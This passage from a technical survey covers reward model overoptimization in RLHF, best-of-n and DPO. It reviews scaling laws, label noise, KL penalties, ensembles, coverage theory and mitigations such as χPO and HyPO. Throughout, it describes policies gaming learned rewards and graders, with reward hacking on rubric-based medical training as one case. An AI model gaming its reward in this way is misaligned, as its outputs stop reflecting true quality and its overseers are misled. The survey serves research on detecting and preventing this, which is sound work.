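For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 samples. They chose their formula for best-of-n reward using data up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), then tested it at n = 60,000 (10 nats), where it held. Their formula for reward under reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training.

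A larger proxy gives a higher and later peak. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depends on the proxy's size, while β shrinks smoothly as the proxy grows. Small changes in β greatly affect the peak. If β were 0.24 instead of 0.2, the peak in the table's second row would come at 20 nats instead of 55, with a height of 1.08.

More data also helps, though Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy law for it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. (A coin toss scores 0.693.)

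### How much of the decline comes from staleness?

A reward model can be overoptimized even if every candidate response comes from the policy that generated its training data. The falling part of the curve therefore can't be taken as a measurement of staleness, even though all the comparisons in these experiments came from the starting policy.

One reason is the *winner's curse*. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to best-of-n. Suppose the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, only half of a response's lead in learned score reflects higher true quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would have an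 expected learned score 4.6 standard deviations (of true quality) above average and an expected true quality 2.3 above. True quality is lower than the score suggests, but it still rises with n.

True quality falls only if some of the reward model's errors are extreme. Suppose the reward model is exact except on one response in 1,000. These glitches get a score of 10 but have an average true quality of 0. The quality of the other responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

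| n | Chance that a glitch wins | Average learned score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.0 | 0.00 |

This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, although the policy here never changed. More old data would probably fix it, since about 200 of every 100,000 old pairs would contain a glitch. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and sufficiently *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, then as the score threshold rises, the responses above it end up no better on average than the original ones.

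Label noise can also produce the decline. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, sampled both the comparisons and the best-of-n candidates from the same fine-tuned model. When they selected responses by the average score of five reward models, true quality declined if they had flipped a quarter of the labels, but not if the labels were clean. Gao and colleagues saw the decline with noiseless labels, so noise isn't necessary.

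*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures the effect of scarce data most thoroughly. One fixed policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, again wrote both the training pairs and, on other prompts, the candidates. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. For each dataset size M, the paper reports the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √log M. If it were exactly proportional, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 pairs would raise it by 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

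The accompanying theory treats response qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the learner gets no information about any others. The best possible gain is therefore the expected maximum of at most 2M draws, which grows with the square root of log M. Real responses are not independent, and reward models generalise from one to another, but the theory predicts the trend well.

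Overoptimization can occur even in a system that uses no comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical prompts was rewarded for meeting written criteria. Its gold score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise accounts for the gap between the proxy and gold scores in the early, linear part of the curve, and that β mostly reflects responses unlike the training data. They did not test this interpretation by replacing the old comparisons with fresh ones, but they calculate that, if α and β stayed the same in every round, refitting the proxy to new comparisons would reduce only the loss due to β.

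The evidence that the shift matters is better for reinforcement learning, because training can make responses common that the old policy rarely wrote. Eisenstein and colleagues trained dialogue policies on human comparisons in which about 8% of the responses were in list format. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected responses, so the labels gave no reason to reward them. After reinforcement learning, about half the outputs of several policies were lists. A reward model's mistake about lists has little effect while lists are rare. The same group saw outright declines in reinforcement learning, where the KL divergence was much larger than in best-of-n.

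Staleness is therefore probably a major cause of the late decline in long reinforcement learning runs. It matters less in best-of-n sampling, because the original policy still generates every candidate. None of these experiments measured how much of the decline is due to staleness.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual defence against overoptimization is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a stronger penalty produced a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The penalised runs followed the same gold-score curve but stopped earlier along it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

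A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also prevent much of the gain. With a quarter of the labels flipped, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model, and the final policy was markedly worse than the best they got by other means. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got their best result with the weakest regularisation they tried. Their peak gold Elo rating was 357 with β = 0.1 and 1,122 with β = 0.002, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. Those runs were short, and the policies moved less than one nat by the smoothed measurements, so they may have ended before any decline began.

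The KL penalty also has a weakness in principle, because it depends on how much the probabilities change and not on how wrong the reward is. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy and an absurd learned reward of 10,000. Producing it once in 1,000 responses adds 10 to the average reward but raises the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy gets an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with almost no gain in true quality. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without bound.

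Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that a policy would gain little from rare, high-scoring outputs, but they are weaker evidence against overoptimization in general. Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not. For example, a reward model that favours length makes errors that depend systematically on the response.

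Early stopping avoids the penalty's side effects, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the learned score doesn't show when that is. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, though it also allows the true reward to improve steadily. A single turning point is easy to search for, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds it using a sample of responses with known true rewards.

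The true rewards must come from a source other than the old comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had not seen those data. The evaluation with the general language model showed more decline. A developer who monitors training with a model fitted to the same stale pairs may therefore stop too late.

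Theory offers a rough guide where no such judge is available. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M. If the budget equals log M and every comparison is relevant to every prompt, it is 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the experiments tested the height of the peak and did not train policies. Stopping at the right time also only avoids the decline after the peak and does not raise the peak itself, which is limited by the reward model.

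### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

An *ensemble* of reward models can raise the peak if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The first row below shows a response that one member scores low, and the second shows a plainer response to which all five give similar scores.

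| Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum (worst case) | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.0 | 0.66 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The mean favours the disputed response, but the two conservative rules favour the plain one. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, gold scores did not decline under either conservative rule. They ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules only reduced the decline, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty required with a single model.

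These proxies were small (44 million parameters in the main runs), and a gold model supplied the labels. With human comparisons and larger reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues got more modest results. On summarisation, best-of-n with one of their largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and one with separately pretrained members raised it to 90%. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was worse overall. Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute, so *multi-head* ensembles share one network and train only several small output layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a version with three heads closed much of the gap between a single reward model and a full ensemble. However, the heads share pretraining, which made ensembles weaker in Eisenstein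 and colleagues' experiments.

No ensemble corrected errors that all its members made. The rise in list-format answers occurred with the ensemble too, and its summaries doubled in length. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why with a short formula. If J judges have equally large errors with average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as

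$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth 1.98. Nor can disagreement reveal the shared part. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as fresh human labels or a verifier, can tell the two apart.

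*Distributionally robust optimization* applies worst-case reasoning to the data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train the reward model on whichever weighting of each batch gives the highest loss, within a set distance of equal weights. In a batch of ten pairs with a permitted distance of 0.1, the method doubles the weight of the pair with the highest loss and drops the pair with the lowest. Policy training then reweights prompts in a similar way. The method improved average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets for base models of two and seven billion parameters, most clearly in reasoning.

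The method was designed to handle a change in prompts. It may also help with stale comparisons by giving rare old pairs more weight, but like any reweighting, it can't supply missing pairs. The policy step also still uses the learned reward as is for whatever the new policy outputs.

### Larger models

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of research on safety and model size, notes that this evidence is limited.

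*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, all with the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models gave the larger policies higher scores. However, the share of criteria newly credited by the grader but rejected by the panel grew at a comparable rate for all three policies. In this setting, larger policies produced better responses but were no less prone to exploit the grader.

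Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger policies peaked earlier in training when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one near step 130. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak in KL divergence, because a larger policy may move further in each step. But a developer who reuses a step count from a small model could overshoot the peak.

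Larger judges generally helped, as the original curves would suggest. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge that answers without reasoning with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. However, a judge's accuracy on held-out stories did not reliably predict how well its policy would perform. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but their policies had lower peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The held-out stories were all written by humans, so the test included none of the policy outputs that the judges would later compare. When a different model judged the best outputs from two of the settings, the non-reasoning judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Their advantage may therefore partly reflect the preferences of the gold judge, which also answers without reasoning.

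The rise and fall has reappeared with newer models and other kinds of reward. But neither Raychev and colleagues nor *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* refits the two original curves, so there is no basis for applying the old values of α and β, or a safe number of nats, to a much larger model.

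## Fixed preference datasets in DPO and similar methods

Training on a fixed dataset can go wrong in DPO even though there is no separate reward model whose scores the policy could exploit. The loss compares only responses in the dataset, but each update also changes the probabilities of responses outside it. If training shifts probability towards those other responses, the loss does not measure their quality.

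### What the DPO loss leaves open

For a single pair, the DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios:

$$g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Training cannot change the last term, so it can lower the loss only by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Halving both probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. The probability removed from the pair must go to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

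Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true reward of A is two points above that of B, so labellers prefer A with probability σ(2), or 88% of the time. The dataset contains unlimited comparisons of A with B and none that involve C. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is e² = 7.4 times as probable as B. Both of these policies satisfy that:

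| Probabilities of A, B and C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference | Implied reward of C minus that of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.863, 0.117, 0.02 | 0.365 | 0.32 nats | −0.57 |
| 0.088, 0.012, 0.90 | 0.365 | 3.23 nats | 5.52 |

DPO uses β times the log-ratio as the reward, which gives the values in the last column. For the policy that mostly writes C, this reward implies that C would beat A 99.6% of the time, although nobody has compared them. C might be an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely writes, or it might be nonsense.

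The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish these policies, since one is ten times as far from the reference as the other. But DPO uses the penalty only to translate rewards into probabilities. It does not measure the divergence, which would require sampling from the current policy. β determines how large a ratio corresponds to a given win rate, but it does not limit how far the whole policy moves.

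A reward model trained on the same comparisons would not learn the right score for C either. However, a KL-penalised policy would generate C 90% of the time only if the reward model scored C 5.5 points above A, and developers can limit the scores. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, fitting the data forces A to 1 and B to −1. C can then at most tie with A, and the best policy generates it no more than 3.5% of the time. The limit has to be tight, because with scores between −5 and 5, the reward model could score A at −3, B at −5 and C at 5, and the policy would generate C 99% of the time.

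Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They write each comparison as a vector with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response. A change to the policy's log-probabilities does not affect the loss if it is orthogonal to all these vectors. Possible responses vastly outnumber comparisons, so many such changes usually exist. Under mild conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data.

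The proof also applies to two other direct alignment methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SLiC. IPO penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and a fixed target. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the difference exceeds a margin. Both losses depend on the same difference as DPO's, so they don't determine C either.

Training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because one exists. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone, giving harmless probabilities of 0.869, 0.118 and 0.013. But a language model's responses share parameters. Suppose training can change only how strongly the policy favours detail, and A has one unit of detail, B none and C three. Making A 7.4 times as probable as B then multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by e⁶,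 or about 403. The policy ends at 0.297, 0.040 and 0.663, with most of its probability on a response that no labeller has seen.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the data. They used a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They first fine-tuned it on one action sequence, then trained it on a single comparison in which that sequence was preferred to another.

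### Which responses the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study what coverage each method needs for a guarantee. They measure coverage by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), assuming that the reference policy generated the dataset. A large ratio means that the policy π produces a response much more often than the reference policy does, so the dataset is likely to contain few examples of it.

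*Global coverage* requires that this ratio not exceed a constant C_glo for any response and any possible policy. One possible policy produces the rarest response every time, so C_glo is at least one divided by that response's reference probability. In the example with A, B and C, C_glo is 50. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, it is at least about 10³⁰.

*Local coverage* requires the ratio to stay below a constant C_KL only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference. Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy, whether the reward is explicit or implied by DPO. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

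$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\;\text{for DPO}\qquad\qquad C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\;\text{for RLHF}$$

The RLHF result assumes that reward scores lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy then stays within 2R′/β nats of the reference, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. With R′ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2 nats, which rules out the policy that writes C 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which allows a policy that writes only C (3.9 nats). A weak penalty can therefore remove most of RLHF's theoretical advantage.

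A counterexample shows that local coverage is not enough for DPO. There are again three responses, but the reference policy generates only two of them. Suppose the rewards that DPO implies for those two are each 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, both responses get e^(−0.1) = 90.5% of the probability they should have, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. Because the reference policy gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. An RLHF policy with bounded scores would never generate that response, because it multiplies the reference probability of zero by a finite factor. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO and conjecture that it extends to related methods.

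The minus infinity overstates the damage because it comes entirely from the penalty. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to the worst possible response lowers the average true reward by at most 0.19. Language models also give every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite. A small divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In the earlier example, a policy writes a one-in-a-billion response once in 1,000 attempts, which barely raises the divergence even though the ratio for that response is a million.

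A stale dataset complicates the theory further, because the reference policy may not have generated it. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse the policy that generates the data separately from the policy in the denominator of the log-ratio. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a worst-case lower bound on the error of any purely offline method. The bound depends on the coverage of the model that generated the responses, even if that model is not the reference policy.

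The least demanding condition, *single-policy coverage*, requires only that the data cover the policy a developer wants to match. Methods that need only this condition rely on *pessimism*, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as lowering estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a pessimistic rule whose regret is at most 2√(C* − 1) times the estimation error, where C* is the average of 1/p and p is the reference probability of the best response. If A is the best response in the example, C* is about 2. But using the rule requires knowing the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every candidate policy, which developers of language models don't know.

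### Why preferred responses can become less probable

During DPO training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often fall together. In the blue-sky example, the reference policy gives answer A a log-probability of −20 and answer B one of −22. A policy that lowers these to −25 and −35 has log-ratios of −5 and −13, so with β = 0.1 its loss is 0.37. This is lower than the 0.47 of the policy that raised A to −18 and lowered B to −25, even though the policy with the lower loss makes A about 150 times less probable than the reference policy does.

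The way developers prepare the reference policy may explain part of the fall. If they fine-tune it on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly typical of its outputs. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's own responses equals −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore expect the average over the preferred responses to fall. Song, Swamy and colleagues doubt the premise, because developers more naturally sample both responses in a pair from the reference policy, which would make the preferred ones better than typical.

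Shared parameters can also cause a preferred response's probability to fall. In the example about detail, A's probability drops from 0.49 to 0.30 even though A wins 88% of its comparisons, because C gains more. This is good if C is better than A. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that such a fall can be beneficial when the reward is a linear function of known features. DPO can then lower the probability of every response in the dataset while raising that of the best response, which is not in the dataset.

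Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct a case where DPO can make the policy worse. In one version, the reference policy writes responses D, E, F and G with probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, and their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner chooses between only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of E and F. If the dataset contains only D and G, both functions fit it equally well, and the learner may pick the swapped one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 raises the probability of F from 5% to 94% and lowers that of D from 50% to 6%, although labellers preferred D to G. The average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

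Scarce labels make the problem worse. Most pairs in real datasets have only one label, so the observed win rate of the preferred response is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the ratio of its probability to the rejected response's grows without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. The loss is minimised when every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has any probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. A larger β slows convergence to such a policy but does not change which policies minimise the loss.

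### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

The decline often began before training had used all the data once, so repeated examples cannot explain it. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies with weak KL constraints did best after about a quarter of the dataset. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and declined almost immediately, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO.

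Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

A developer could not have found the peak from the training statistics, because for a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The smallest model's implied rewards depended most on length, and every model's implied rewards depended more on length under tighter KL constraints. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features,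 much as the policy in the example above extrapolates from detail.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained larger models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on UltraFeedback and a second dataset of over 100,000 comparisons. A reward model scored the outputs on 433 prompts against those of several other models. Neither making the preferred responses more probable nor widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably improved the result. On UltraFeedback, a curve with a single turning point fitted the relationship between the preferred responses' log-probability and the win rate about 25% better than a straight line did.

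Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found that performance first improved and then declined as the preferred responses became less probable. Some fall in that probability is therefore compatible with good training, and a developer who prevents any fall may lose part of the improvement.

Shi, Land and colleagues propose two warning signs that require no new labels. The first is a drop in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens. Entropy rises at first as the preferred tokens become less dominant, but if it then falls, other tokens are starting to dominate. The second is a drop in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-response.

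These experiments show that training on a fixed dataset can go too far, but not how much of the decline is due to staleness. Measuring that requires experiments that vary where the pairs come from.

### Adding a supervised loss

Several corrections keep the dataset fixed. They add no human judgements about C, so they can only choose more cautiously among the policies that fit the data.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a term that rewards the policy for imitating preferred responses:

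$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The constant η sets the strength of the new term. This regularized preference optimization (RPO) comes from a worst-case problem in which the policy must do well against a reward model chosen both to fit the comparisons and to give the policy a low score relative to the preferred responses. In the example with A, B and C, the new term is smallest when A is as probable as possible, so C's probability goes to zero even if C is the best answer.

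Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against any policy the data cover shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. They assume that the reward class contains the true reward. The proof for the practical loss also requires a form of convexity. For any two reward models, the class must contain a third that does at least as well as a mixture of the two under every policy. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not, and prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

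The measured gains are modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models with about seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each test used 150 examples, so the standard error is up to four percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO did keep the probability of preferred responses higher, but results from Shi, Land and colleagues suggest that this doesn't reliably indicate quality. They report that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron also add such a term, partly to preserve formatting.

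### Replacing the KL penalty with a stronger one

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. *Chi-squared divergence* depends on the average of the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when a policy favours responses that are rare in the data. It also limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on the new policy's responses than on the reference policy's. For the two policies in the table above, the chi-squared divergences are 0.28 and 19.8, which differ by a factor of 70, while the KL divergences differ by a factor of 10.

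Their method, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π_θ/π_ref. A reward advantage of R can then multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and 22,000. In the example with D, E, F and G, χPO uses the same wrong reward as DPO but raises F to only 26%, and D rises to 72%. The average true reward increases from 0.30 to 0.36. A larger β would also help DPO here (it reaches 0.33 with β = 0.5), but Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO needs exponentially more data than χPO to match a policy that always writes D.

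With n comparisons, χPO falls short of any chosen policy by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is now the average ratio π/π_ref of that policy alone. This single-policy guarantee requires a policy class that contains the optimum and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have such a guarantee for general preferences. The best β depends on the coverage, which is unknown, but a default value still gives a somewhat weaker bound.

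The theory also limits how large the implied rewards can be. The original example needs this limit because the χPO loss alone still allows a policy that writes C 90% of the time. Under χPO, that policy implies that C is 50 points better than A, compared with 5.5 under DPO, so even a loose limit excludes it. In practice, χPO clips only the implied reward differences between responses in the dataset, so the limit remains an assumption for other responses.

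Huang and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to compare the methods on summarisation, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a common baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
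| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference is within the noise, but χPO does much less damage when the developer trains for too long or chooses too small a β.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model but keep training offline. They fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons, score the responses once, and train the policy so that its implied rewards match the scores:

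$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_1)-g_\theta(y_2)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

The target is now a finite number, so a single label can't push the ratio between two probabilities towards infinity. The pairs also need no human labels, so a developer could add C to the data and let the reward model score it. Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as the RLHF objective if the responses are diverse enough. A pessimistic version takes a family of plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one, which amounts to adding a KL term. It relies on at least one model in the family approximating people's preferences reasonably well.

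In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased. The pessimistic version did particularly well. But a policy that matches a reward model also inherits its mistakes, including those about C.

Whether a reward model is worth adding depends partly on which model is too restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is too restricted, and the reverse holds if only the reward class is. With limited data, a reward model can have an advantage even when neither class is too restricted. In one constructed task, the reward depends on only k of d features. By exploiting this, a reward model trained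 on n samples can keep its error to at most order √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With k = 10, d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, these come to 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

### Sampling only for the KL term

Song, Swamy and colleagues add the missing KL penalty in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). HyPO applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and, at each step, samples responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. These samples need no labels or reward scores. In the example with A, B and C, even a very small weight on the KL penalty favours a policy that produces C about 2.8% of the time.

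If the constraint keeps the policy within 2R′/β nats of the reference, DPO gets the same guarantee as RLHF and needs only local coverage. HyPO approximates the constraint with a penalty whose weight the developer has to tune.

On summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO improved on DPO at both model sizes:

| Pythia model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence | HyPO divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
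| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 nats | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 nats | 49.0 nats |

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation. Song, Swamy and colleagues suggest that this may be because a separate reward model generalises better. HyPO is also less convenient than DPO because the model has to generate text during training.

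Both χPO and HyPO penalise distance from the reference policy. This distance measures uncertainty well if the reference policy generated the dataset, but less well if the comparisons came from an older or different model. For this case, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. It has a single-policy guarantee in the tabular setting, where each response has its own parameters. In a language model, shared parameters could lead all the policies to make the same mistake about C, a weakness already seen in ensembles of reward models.

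## Does fresh data beat old data?

A developer can get the judgements that a fixed dataset lacks by sampling new responses from the current policy and having them compared.

It is hard to show that fresh responses produce a better model, because switching from old data to new usually changes several things at once. The new responses may be better written, cover more kinds of answer or reach training in a different order, and any of these could explain an improvement. Many studies also take their "old" data from a different model. That data can be a poor match for the policy from the first update, whereas samples from an earlier version of the same model start as a good match and become less so as the policy changes.

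### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline methods, both using the IPO loss, is still the most careful attempt to separate these factors. Their policies and proxy preference models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model stood in for people. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Before preference training, they fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses of every pair, so the fixed datasets roughly match that policy's outputs. The offline method therefore comes close to training on the starting policy's own old samples.

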